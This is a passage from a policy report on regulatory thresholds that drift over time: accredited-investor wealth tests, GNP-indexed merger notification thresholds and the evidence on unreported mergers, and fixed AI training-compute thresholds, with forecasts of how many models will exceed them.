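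Dodd-Frank indexed the test for "qualified clients", who are wealthy enough that investment advisers may charge them a share of their gains. Congress required an inflation adjustment every five years, rounded to the nearest $100,000. The net worth threshold was $2 million in 2011 and rose from $2.2 million to $2.7 million in June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). For the accredited investor thresholds, Congress required only reviews. Three reviews have left the dollar amounts unchanged, which suggests that requiring reviews is a poor substitute for indexing.

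### Wealth as a stand-in for competence

Critics of the present test disagree about whether to narrow or widen it. Investor advocates and state regulators think it already admits too many people. The state regulators' association recommended a narrower definition in 2023, while a forum of small businesses wanted a wider one, according to freewritings.law (2023). The Consumer Federation of America (2020) asked the SEC to be strict about who can do without the Act's protection. In a letter quoted in Financial Planning's *SEC opens gates to accredited investor status*, it said some unsophisticated people qualify only through retirement savings "they can ill-afford to put at risk".

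Several SEC commissioners and companies that raise money privately object to any wealth test. In 2020 Commissioner Hester Peirce said the standard discriminates against sophisticated people with modest incomes. Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, asked in 2026 why the law should shut out a finance professor earning $100,000 while presuming that heirs are better qualified.

Carman and colleagues' data partly support him. Accredited investors correctly answered an average of 5.9 of 11 questions about mutual funds, compared with 3.7 for other investors. But scores varied widely within each group. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about a fifth of accredited investors scored below the average for other investors, and about a fifth of other investors scored above the accredited average. An average of 5.9 is also unimpressive, given that mutual funds are simpler than most private investments.

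This is a good argument against using wealth to test knowledge, but it doesn't address the other half of the definition, the ability to bear a loss. The professor may understand a start-up's accounts perfectly and still be unable to afford losing the savings she invests in it. The argument doesn't justify the drift either. Inflation has admitted far more people than any professional licence, and qualifying because of inflation is no evidence of competence.

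Indexing also has a drawback. Commenters told the SEC in 2020 that the existing thresholds already affect regions unevenly, because incomes and property values differ so much. An income threshold of $607,568 would leave very few accredited investors in poor or rural areas, where start-ups rely on local money.

### Evidence of harm

Nobody can say with much confidence whether the newly eligible households have suffered. Most have not used their eligibility. In Carman and colleagues' survey, 4.3 percent of accredited investors, or about half a percent of the population, reported owning private funds or offerings. Accredited investors were also more likely than other investors (16.6 percent versus 10.1 percent) to say that someone had once persuaded them to invest by promising a high or guaranteed return. That question was meant to detect fraud, but it was not specific to private offerings,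 and some people may have been thinking of an ordinary bank deposit. Older people with more money have also had more chances to meet a swindler.

The SEC says it knows of no evidence that the 2020 licences have caused problems for investor protection, but that is weak reassurance. Commissioners Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, who voted against the change, complained that the SEC could not say how many private offerings take place. In the 2023 review, SEC staff admitted that they knew little about how sophisticated accredited investors are or what information they receive. Licensed brokers are also a poor guide to how retired savers would fare.

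Returns are equally uncertain. Benjamin Schiffrin of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, claims that private investments "do not offer greater returns" and come with less disclosure and weaker legal remedies, according to Common Dreams' *Trump SEC Accused of Letting Wall Street 'Prey On' Everyday Americans*. The SEC expects wider access to help people diversify. Neither statement measures what households that qualified through drift have earned or lost.

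### New routes in, same numbers

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly add ways to qualify. In February 2025 Mark Uyeda, then the SEC's acting chairman, listed an inflation adjustment as one option but favoured a sliding scale, according to Mondaq's *SEC Acting Chair Remarks On Private Capital-Raising And Retail Access*. In one illustration, someone with less than $100,000 in securities could put 5 percent of them into private companies each year, and someone with $100,000 to $500,000 could put in 10 percent. A sliding scale accounts for a person's ability to bear a loss better than the present all-or-nothing test does. Inflation would not erode the percentages, but the dollar bands would still need indexing.

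A House bill would let people qualify as accredited investors by getting professional advice from an adviser or broker (Almazora, *New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients*, July 2026).

On 30 September 2026 the SEC asked for comments on admitting accountants, financial planners and several other credential holders as accredited investors, along with anyone over 18 who passes a new exam. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, would write the exam. Candidates would pay about $100 and have two hours to answer about 75 multiple-choice questions, and a pass would last ten years, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposal* (2026). Those who fail could try again after 30 days, but anyone who failed three times within two years would have to wait 180 days, according to Legal 500's *SEC Proposes Rule Changes And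 Seeks Comments On Additional Accredited Investor Pathways* (2026). Comments are open until 4 December 2026.

The exam would address the complaint about the finance professor. How much a pass proves depends on the exam's difficulty, and the SEC plans to model it on FINRA's entry-level industry exam. NASAA, the state regulators' association, had already told Congress that it opposes using that exam for this purpose and wants practical experience to count too. Schiffrin objects that someone could pass without being able to afford any loss.

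None of this changes the $200,000 or $1 million thresholds. The new routes would add to the old ones, so inflation would remain the largest source of new accredited investors.

In a companion proposal, the SEC would replace the indexed wealth tests for qualified clients with the accredited investor definition, whose fixed amounts have never been indexed, according to National Law Review's *Rethinking the 'Qualified Client' Standard*. An adviser could then charge performance fees to someone with just over $1 million, where the threshold is now $2.7 million. A few people who qualify now would no longer do so, such as those with large accounts but heavy debts. The SEC would weaken indexing by switching tests, whereas British governments did so by suspending it.

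### Who would resist a correction

Sellers gain most directly when a permission threshold drifts, because private funds and brokers get millions of potential customers without lobbying for an amendment. Advisor Perspectives' *The SEC Should Protect Investors, Not Private Funds* (2026) argues that the September package makes it far easier for fund managers to tap ordinary people's savings. *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam* (Alois, 2026) reports that Vlad Tenev, chief executive of the trading app Robinhood, has publicly supported the exam.

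Financial firms therefore take opposite sides depending on the threshold. Banks want a higher threshold for cash reports because drift there costs them money, while firms that sell private investments have reason to leave the accredited investor thresholds alone. In 2022, the SEC's small business advisory committee recommended against raising the amounts but suggested considering periodic indexing from then on, which would limit future drift and keep all the customers whom past drift had brought in.

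Self-interest is only part of the explanation. Raising the cash report threshold would take nothing away from bank customers, but fully indexing the accredited investor thresholds would have removed a permission from almost 16 million households in 2022. Some of them use it, and others would resent losing it even if they had never used it. When the SEC asked in 2020 about a one-time adjustment for inflation since 1982, the comments were mixed and it left the amounts unchanged.

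Households that might want the old protection back will find it hard to ask for, because they may not know they have lost it. A bank customer sees the cash report being filled in, but a retired couple may learn that they are accredited only when someone offers to sell them an investment.

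## Merger notification thresholds that rise with the economy

American companies that plan a large merger must notify the government and wait before they complete it. For almost 25 years the duty applied above a fixed threshold of $15 million, which, like the others, caught smaller deals in real terms as prices rose. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million and tied it to national output, and by 2026 it had reached $133.9 million. The number of reported deals has been fairly steady since indexing began, apart from booms and slumps. But the higher threshold has let many mergers between competitors go ahead without government review.

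### Notice before a merger

The duty to notify comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Before then, competitors could merge quietly and hope the authorities would find out too late, since courts were reluctant to break up a company once its parts had been combined. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, describes how El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

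Under the Act, the buyer and the seller each file a form with two agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ). They must then wait, usually for 30 days. If one of the agencies wants to know more, it issues a Second Request, which is a demand for further documents. The companies can't close the deal until they have complied and usually waited another 30 days. The agency can then sue to block the merger. A company that fails to file when required can face a penalty of up to $53,088 a day.

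Most deals go through quickly. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,006 reported deals. The agencies opened initial investigations into about one in ten and issued Second Requests in 41.

### From $15 million to $50 million

Under the original threshold, a deal was exempt if it was worth less than $15 million and the smaller party had less than $10 million in assets, as Wollmann explains in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. Consumer prices tripled between 1976 and 2000, so $15 million in 2000 was worth only about $5 million in 1976 dollars. National output, not adjusted for inflation, grew more than fivefold over the same period.

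Congress amended the Act in 2000, and the $50 million threshold took effect in February 2001. The amendment made up for inflation but not for economic growth. By 2000, the old threshold would have had to rise to about $45 million to keep its 1976 purchasing power, and to about $82 million to stay as large relative to the economy.

FTC and DOJ's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2005* gives the number of deals reported before and after the change.

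| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Share with a Second Request |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 3,087 | 3.5% |
| 1998 | 4,728 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 4,926 | 2.1% |
| 2001 | 2,376 | 3.1% |
| 2002 | 1,187 | 4.3% |
| 2003 | 1,014 | 3.6% |
| 2005 | 1,695 | 3.1% |

The 60 percent rise in filings between 1996 and 2000 came mostly from a merger boom, since prices rose by only about a tenth in those years. Because the thresholds were not indexed, the Act had already come to cover smaller and smaller companies, and the boom then led many of them to file. By 2000, only about one filing in fifty led to a Second Request.

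Filings fell by 76 percent in two years. The agencies attribute the fall "to a considerable extent" to the amendment, though the end of the boom also explains some of it. The share of filings that led to a Second Request, an in-depth investigation, doubled. But the agencies carried out about half as many of these investigations as in 2000, because there were far fewer filings.

### Working out the 2026 threshold

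The amendment also ordered the FTC to adjust the threshold every year from 2005 by the change in gross national product (GNP). GNP is the money value of everything that a country's residents and companies produce, at home or abroad, and in the United States it is very close to GDP. The calculation is

threshold = $50 million × (GNP in the last fiscal year / GNP in fiscal 2003)

The first adjustment raised the threshold to $53.1 million and the second to $56.7 million, according to Mondaq's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Amendments* (2006). For 2026, the ratio is about 2.678, which gives the $133.9 million threshold in the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), effective 17 February. The agency has no discretion over the amount. The calculation excludes growth between 2001 and 2003 because the base year is 2003.

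Consumer prices rose by about 75 percent over the same 22 years. A threshold indexed to consumer prices, as income tax brackets are, would be about $87 million in 2026. The actual threshold is about $47 million higher, almost entirely because of real economic growth. The United States has about 18 percent more people than in 2003, and output per person is roughly 30 percent higher after inflation, so the economy is about 50 percent larger in real terms.

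The filing fees in the same official notice provide a smaller version of this comparison. The fee a company pays depends on the size of the deal. Since 2022 Congress has tied the size cutoffs for each fee to GNP and the fees themselves to consumer prices. By 2026 the cutoffs had risen by 17 percent and the fees by about 9 percent.

The $15 million threshold that Congress set in 1976 would be about $84 million today if it had risen with prices, which is less than the current threshold. It would be about $240 million if it had risen with economic output, which is more than the current threshold.

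When GNP falls, the threshold falls too. It dropped from $65.2 million to $63.4 million in 2010 because output had shrunk in the recession, although consumer prices had hardly changed. It dropped again in 2021, from $94 million to $92 million, after the first months of the pandemic. Some companies therefore had to report deals that they would not have had to report a year earlier. A threshold has to fall when the economy shrinks if it is to stay the same size relative to the economy, but Congress chose a different rule for the filing fees, which follow consumer prices only when prices rise.

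### The size of the companies

A deal worth more than $133.9 million but no more than $535.5 million needs a report only if the companies also meet the size-of-person test. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) explains that one side must generally have at least $267.8 million in total assets or annual sales, and the other at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies no longer matters. All these amounts rise with GNP.

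The test spares small companies, but it can also exempt an important deal. Suppose a drug maker with billions in sales pays $400 million for a start-up that has one promising drug, $5 million in the bank and no revenue. Nearly the whole price is for the patents. Accounting rules generally keep patents that a company developed itself off its balance sheet, so the start-up has less than $26.8 million in assets. Neither side has to report the deal, though both would have to if the price were $540 million.

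### Filings since 2005

If indexing works, the number of reported deals should rise and fall with the merger market but show little long-term growth. The figures below come from the agencies' annual reports. Dierking's *FTC and DOJ Release Report of 2016 HSR Activity* gives the figures for 2007, 2009 and 2015. A note on Mondaq gives the 2014 figure and a growth rate, from which the 2013 figure is calculated.

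| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Fiscal year | Deals reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,695 | 2018 | 2,111 |
| 2007 | 2,201 | 2019 | 2,089 |
| 2009 | 716 | 2020 | 1,637 |
| 2013 | about 1,330 | 2021 | 3,520 |
| 2014 | 1,663 | 2022 | 3,152 |
| 2015 | 1,801 | 2023 | 1,805 |
| 2016 | 1,832 | 2024 | 2,031 |
| 2017 | 2,052 | 2025 | 2,006 |

The number of reported mergers swings widely, from 716 in the financial crisis to 3,520 in the boom of 2021. An index tied to the whole economy could not prevent this, because mergers rise and fall much more sharply than output. Over longer periods, the number has changed little. Companies reported about 2,020 deals a year from 2016 to 2019 and about 1,950 a year from 2023 to 2025, although the economy had grown by nearly half in money terms. Filings in 2025 were only 18 percent higher than in 2005 and lower than in 2007.

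A steady count does not prove that the Act covers a steady share of all mergers, since nobody has a full count of the unreported ones. The mix of reported deals has also changed. Deals worth $1 billion or more rose from 13.5 percent of the total in 2016 to 31.8 percent in 2025, which the agencies describe as a trend toward larger and more complex deals. Part of this rise occurred because the $1 billion line stayed fixed while output grew by about 60 percent. The rest suggests that large deals have become more common. Still, none of the fixed thresholds on income, cash or wealth has produced nearly as steady a count.

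### What happened to the deals below the line

The sudden jump in the threshold from $15 million to $50 million let economists study the effect of no longer requiring reports on smaller mergers. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared mergers before and after the change. He divided them into deals large enough to need a report throughout and "newly exempt" deals, which needed one only until 2001. Within each group, he separated mergers between competitors, meaning companies in the same industry, from all others.

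This double comparison rules out other explanations. A general slump in mergers would have affected competitors and non-competitors alike, and a general rise in mergers between competitors would have shown up among the large deals too. Only a rise in mergers between competitors that was confined to the newly exempt group would suggest that the threshold was the cause.

His sample covers more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. The yearly averages below come from Wollmann's (2018) *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* and exclude 2001.

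| Yearly average | Before 2001 | After 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals: notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt deals: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Larger deals: notifications | 1,240 | 950 |
| Larger deals: investigations | 286 | 250 |

Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell by more than 90 percent, while those of larger deals fell by an eighth. The figure of 12 is an estimate that Wollmann made by doubling the DOJ's number, because the FTC's was not available, but a much higher true figure would change the pattern completely.

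Congress gave up a source of investigations to reduce the paperwork. Before 2001, reports on the smaller deals led to about 135 investigations a year, or 8 percent of those notifications, compared with 23 percent for the larger deals. As with the cash report, the smaller filings were individually less productive, but there were enough of them that the loss was considerable.

Wollmann estimates that the amendment led to about 324 more mergers between competitors each year. Presumably, the companies would not have tried these mergers if the agencies might have examined and blocked them. The estimate falls to 235 a year when he excludes deals above $150 million, and to 241 when he excludes software companies, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

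The Act forbids companies from manipulating a deal's price to avoid a report, for example by setting it just below $50 million. Such manipulation would be hard to detect in the data, because people like round numbers. Wollmann found 293 deals at exactly $50 million and only 5 to 10 in each of the narrow price ranges around it.

Many companies kept the price secret instead. Nearly 60 percent of the mergers in Wollmann's later study of undisclosed deals have no published value. After 2001, such deals grew by almost 50 percent relative to those with a published value, and mergers between competitors accounted for much of the growth. Lawyers commonly warn clients that announcing a deal can alert authorities who would otherwise miss it. Most of the hidden prices that Wollmann could infer from company accounts were between $10 million and $100 million, so most of those deals would have needed a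 report under the original Act. His first study left out all deals with undisclosed prices, so it probably understated the effect.

### Does it do any harm?

Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but not that those mergers were harmful. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they shared an industry code, but an industry is often far larger than the markets in which its companies compete. For example, two funeral homes a thousand miles apart share a code but have no customers in common. In 52 of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, the official industry was at least 100 times as large as the apparent market.

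The data also don't show which mergers raised prices and which made the companies more efficient. Stapp suggests that some companies may only have wanted to avoid legal costs or a mistaken challenge to a harmless deal. The agencies blocked about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after, which is too few to show whether enforcement weakened. Blocked deals are also a narrow measure of enforcement, because most challenged mergers go ahead in a changed form. Wollmann wrote that his findings do not settle which threshold is best, because an exemption also frees the agencies to work on other cases.

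*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* gives some support to the first half of Wollmann's argument. It compares industries with more and less exposure to the amendment over two decades, and links the amendment to more deals within the same industry and more deals by repeat buyers. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* finds that when a company makes an acquisition too small to report, investors bid up the shares of both the buyer and its competitors. The competitors' gain is more telling, because a merger that reduced competition would help them too, while one that only made the buyer more efficient would usually hurt them.

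The best evidence of harm comes from kidney dialysis. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they go to a clinic near home. Because the government sets most prices, clinics compete mainly on quality. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann followed about 4,000 ownership changes between 1996 and 2017, only around half of which had to be reported.

The FTC made the buyer sell clinics in almost 90 percent of reported acquisitions that would have left very little local competition. It almost never did so for unreported acquisitions, even when the buyer ended up with a local monopoly. After unreported acquisitions that greatly reduced competition, the survival rate of patients fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and the share who were hospitalized rose by 4 points from 64 percent. Wollmann estimates that requiring reports of every dialysis merger would have produced about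 $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the agencies $10 million.

This study largely answers Stapp's objection for one industry, because it uses real local markets and measures what happened to patients. Its cost estimate leaves out the companies' own expenses, but those would have to be enormous to reverse the result. It is harder to say how far the finding applies to other industries. Hospitals, vets and waste collection also have small local markets, but in most industries prices can change freely and quality is harder to measure.

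The dialysis results cast doubt on the assumption behind any threshold based on deal size, which is that small deals do little harm. They are not, strictly speaking, evidence against indexing, because a single clinic is worth $3 million to $5 million, which was also below the threshold in 1976.

Indexing to output makes this problem worse over time. A $100 million merger between the only two hospitals in a town needs no report in 2026, but it would have needed one if the threshold had followed consumer prices. Indexing to output makes sense if the harm from a merger depends on its size relative to the national economy, but there is no reason to raise the threshold faster than prices if the harm depends on how many competitors are left nearby. An AI threshold set relative to the frontier has the same weakness.

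Annual increases in the merger notification threshold since 2005 have only kept pace with the economy, and most of the loss in coverage came from one jump in 2001. Critics sometimes overstate their case by treating every annual increase as a new exemption. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), for instance, describes the threshold as rising significantly over time and says that the vast majority of mergers escape review as a result.

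### Challenging a deal without a report

The Act determines which mergers companies must report, not which are legal. The agencies can challenge a merger of any size, before or after it closes, so in principle the threshold shouldn't protect a harmful deal.

The agencies seldom use this power. They took action against 18 mergers in fiscal 2025, and only two had not been reported, one for each agency. Senator Philip Hart, a sponsor of the Act, complained in 1975 that officials had to learn about mergers from the newspapers, and for small deals they largely still do. By the time they hear of one, the companies may have combined their staff and closed duplicate sites, which would make the merger as hard to undo as El Paso's.

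California, New York, Oregon and Illinois are among the states that now require notice of health care mergers, and Washington, California and Colorado have notice rules covering all industries. A special rule for sectors with small local markets makes more sense than a lower national threshold, which would bring back thousands of forms about harmless deals. Wollmann suggests a shorter form for small deals, which would serve much the same purpose as a special rule.

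### More questions for the same companies

An index determines who must file, but Congress and the agencies can still require more from those who do. Before 2001 every filing cost $45,000. In 2026 the fee ranges from $35,000 for the smallest reportable deals to $2.46 million for those of $5.869 billion or more.

On 10 February 2025 the agencies also began to require a much more detailed notification form, covering the deal, the structure of the companies and the markets in which they compete. They argued that the previous form, nearly 50 years old, collected too little information about modern mergers for them to spot problems within 30 days. A $130 million deal was above the threshold both before and after that date, so the annual adjustment did nothing to limit the extra work for a company making one.

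On 12 February 2026 a federal district court in Texas struck down the new form, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling while the FTC appeals. Companies have gone back to the old form, although the agencies still accept the new one. The agencies asked for public comments on the form in March, and the FTC is considering a new rule whatever happens in court. In August, Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026) still advised companies to watch for one.

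## How fixed training-compute thresholds drift

The merger notification threshold, which is adjusted for growth in US output, has risen about 2.7-fold in 22 years. Frontier AI developers have been increasing the compute in their largest training runs about fivefold every year. A threshold written as a fixed number of operations therefore falls behind the frontier much faster than a fixed sum of money falls behind prices.

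More models cross a fixed training-compute threshold as training runs get larger, computation gets cheaper and the number of developers grows. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers build more capable models without crossing it.

### Larger training runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The 90 percent confidence range is four to six times a year.

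Developers increase training compute mostly by spending more. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips have delivered about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed figure. Part of the money pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI found that their duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year.

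The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the largest model of that year, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the threshold was about a fifth of the largest run. The largest known run since then, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold is now about a fiftieth of the largest known run.

### What a threshold-size run costs

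Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out in 2024 what a developer would have to spend to reach each threshold. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that the developer rented H100 chips, then Nvidia's newest, for $2 an hour. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At 40 percent efficiency, that comes to 2.88 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so

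chip hours = 10²⁵ / (2.88 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 3.47 million

cost = 3.47 million × $2 ≈ $6.9 million

Clark added 50% for bugs and failed attempts, which brought the cost to $10.4 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $104 million for 10²⁶ FLOP.

Those prices are now out of date. If chip rents have fallen as fast as performance per dollar has risen by Epoch's measure, they have dropped by a factor of about 2.7 in two and a half years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would now cost around $4 million, and one of 10²⁶ around $38 million. These estimates are rough, because performance per dollar improves unevenly as buyers move to each new generation of chips, and rents also depend on how scarce chips are.

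Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected. Few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French developer Mistral was one of them, and Epoch later estimated its Mistral Large model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold.

Performing 10²⁵ operations is now a small job for the richest developers. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. At the speed Clark assumed, it could perform 10²⁵ operations in less than two and a half hours, although a real training run on that many chips would be somewhat slower.

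### More developers, and more models from each

Epoch's latest list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models from 12 companies trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. The others include models from Huawei, ByteDance and the Saudi oil company Aramco, so by then companies well beyond a handful of American laboratories had crossed the threshold.

A single company can also cross the threshold many times. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. A lab with the equivalent of a million H100s, less than OpenAI had by the end of 2025, could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about twice the EU threshold.

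The number of models has grown far more slowly than the compute used to train them. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the number of notable models with known training compute grows by 18 percent a year, and the number within a factor of ten of the largest training run grows by 11 percent. Most of the drift therefore comes from larger runs and would continue even if no new developer entered the market.

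### Better algorithms below the threshold

If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a capability that once took C operations takes

compute needed after t years = C / gᵗ

Epoch cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor, g, of between 1.8 and 5.3. Over three years, the lower rate cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 6 and the higher rate by about 150. Matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would then take between 7 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, both below the EU threshold.

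The drift of a fixed compute threshold is more like deflation than inflation, because the same number of operations yields more capability every year. The threshold therefore becomes more permissive in terms of capability, even as it becomes stricter relative to the largest training run.

Open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within about a year, according to Epoch AI. A model small enough for such a chip might have 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, roughly a quarter of the EU threshold. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

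Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring smaller, poorer developers within its scope, which they see as a reason to raise it, so no single index can address both concerns.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They used Epoch's database of notable models, which covers models that are highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, historically important or the best of their time at some task. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because the data for that year looked incomplete.

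Kumar and Manning first projected the total compute available for AI. It had grown 6.3-fold a year in the database, but Romeo Dean's detailed forecast put future growth at 3.4-fold a year. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which they admit is subjective, and got a median growth rate of 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40 percent of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running models for customers.

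They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, the division followed a simple rule:

share of compute in models up to size m = (m / M)ᵏ

Here M is the largest training run of the year, and k varied between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run use 90 percent of the compute, and models between a tenth and a hundredth of its size use 9 percent. The second group uses a tenth as much compute in total, but each of its models also uses about a tenth as much, so the two groups contain about the same number of models.

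The number of models in each band depends on how concentrated the industry is. There is enough compute for about 5 models in a band if the largest run uses half of all training compute, and for about 56 if it uses 5 percent. Kumar and Manning ran their simulation 1,000 times, varying the largest run's share between those two values. The table shows their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

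| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Total above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first three rows are running totals, and they rise faster each year. The last row counts only new models and stays almost flat. Both patterns follow from the equal bands. If each band gains n models a year, the number of new models above a fixed threshold T is roughly

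new models per year ≈ n × log₁₀(M / T)

Suppose n is 15 and the largest run grows fourfold in a year. The logarithm rises by 0.6, so about nine more models cross the threshold than in the year before. The median forecast is similar, with 22 new models above 10²⁵ in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 over the next three years. A frontier-relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest run always covers one band, so its yearly count stays near n.

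Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90 percent range. This is limited support for the method, because they had fitted it to data from the same years and the ranges are wide. For 2021, they estimated 5 to 34 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a median of 9, and the actual number was 19. The actual number varied between 7 and 19 over the four years, so a regulator with a frontier-relative threshold should not expect 14 to 16 models every year.

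Kumar and Manning's medians are probably too low for thresholds far below the frontier, because the database misses many smaller models. By 2028, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will be one of those smaller models. When they allowed for this by setting k between 0.5 and 0.7, their median for 2028 rose from 165 to 359, and the top of the range rose to 637.

None of these figures forecasts how many models the law will cover. Kumar and Manning note that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model that a company trains and releases only elsewhere, such as in China. The AI Act covers only general-purpose models, which may exclude image and video generators, and it might not apply to models released before August 2025. The rules could also discourage companies from releasing covered models. On the other hand, the rules might also cover companies that modify someone else's model,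 which the forecast leaves out. Regulators could also change the thresholds.

### Epoch's projection and the counts so far

Epoch made a separate projection a month later. It estimated the largest future training run from investment, chip performance and training length, then used historical patterns to estimate how many smaller runs would accompany it. Its medians are about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026, 30 at the start of 2027 and 80 at the start of 2028. Kumar and Manning's medians for nearly the same dates are 7, 24 and 47.

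Epoch's median projection reaches 235 models by 2030, assuming that the hardware for the largest training run costs $200 billion by then. If investment stalls at $30 billion and only three models a year come close to the largest, the total is 61. If investment reaches $1 trillion and many developers keep up, the total is 528. Epoch first assumed more investment but lowered its assumptions in the middle and high cases because training all those models would have needed an implausible amount of electricity.

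The two forecasts agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since both rely on Epoch's database. Epoch's historical test was stricter than Kumar and Manning's because it used only data from before the years it predicted. Its two-year predictions were off by an average of 5 models and its five-year predictions by 8.5.

Past model counts are firmer evidence of drift than either forecast. Only 2 notable models had exceeded 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2020, and 54 had by the end of 2023. Epoch has also searched for all models above that level, notable or not. It found 81 in an early survey, more than 180 in a later one and at least 324 by May 2025. Some of that increase must come from better searching, but a rule set at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 would have gone from covering a couple of models to covering hundreds in about five years.

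Epoch counted 33 models above the EU's threshold by mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. The count of 33 is close to Kumar and Manning's median forecast, which was 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. No newer public count of this kind appears to exist. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold within months.

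### How the speed compares with inflation

Inflation eroded the $10,000 cash report threshold about 7.3-fold in 51 years, by GAO's figures. If the largest training run grows g-fold a year, a compute threshold loses as much ground against the frontier in

years = ln 7.3 / ln g

This gives about 17 months if g is 4 and about 15 if g is 5, so a fixed compute threshold falls behind roughly 35 to 40 times as fast as the cash threshold did.

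Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. They could respond by using more chips, but the leading laboratories have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI points out that this cannot continue indefinitely. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest runs grew only that fast, the same erosion would take about 26 months, which is still more than 20 times as fast as erosion by inflation.

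Coverage grows much less than one would expect from these speeds. Inflation multiplied the number of cash reports at least tenfold, because many more people handle $10,000 than handle seven times as much. The number of training runs falls less steeply with size. By the formula above, 7.3-fold growth in the largest run adds about 13 models to each year's total, an increase of about 60 percent over the 22 new models forecast for 2025.

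The absolute numbers are also small. The median forecast for 2028 is 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP, while the US antitrust agencies received about 2,000 merger notifications in fiscal 2025. An AI regulator has more to examine in each case, since developers of covered models must evaluate them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the EU still has far fewer cases to handle than FinCEN, which receives 20 million forms a year.

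The speed of drift alone cannot settle whether the threshold should rise, since a model does not become safer when larger ones overtake it.

### What the public estimates miss

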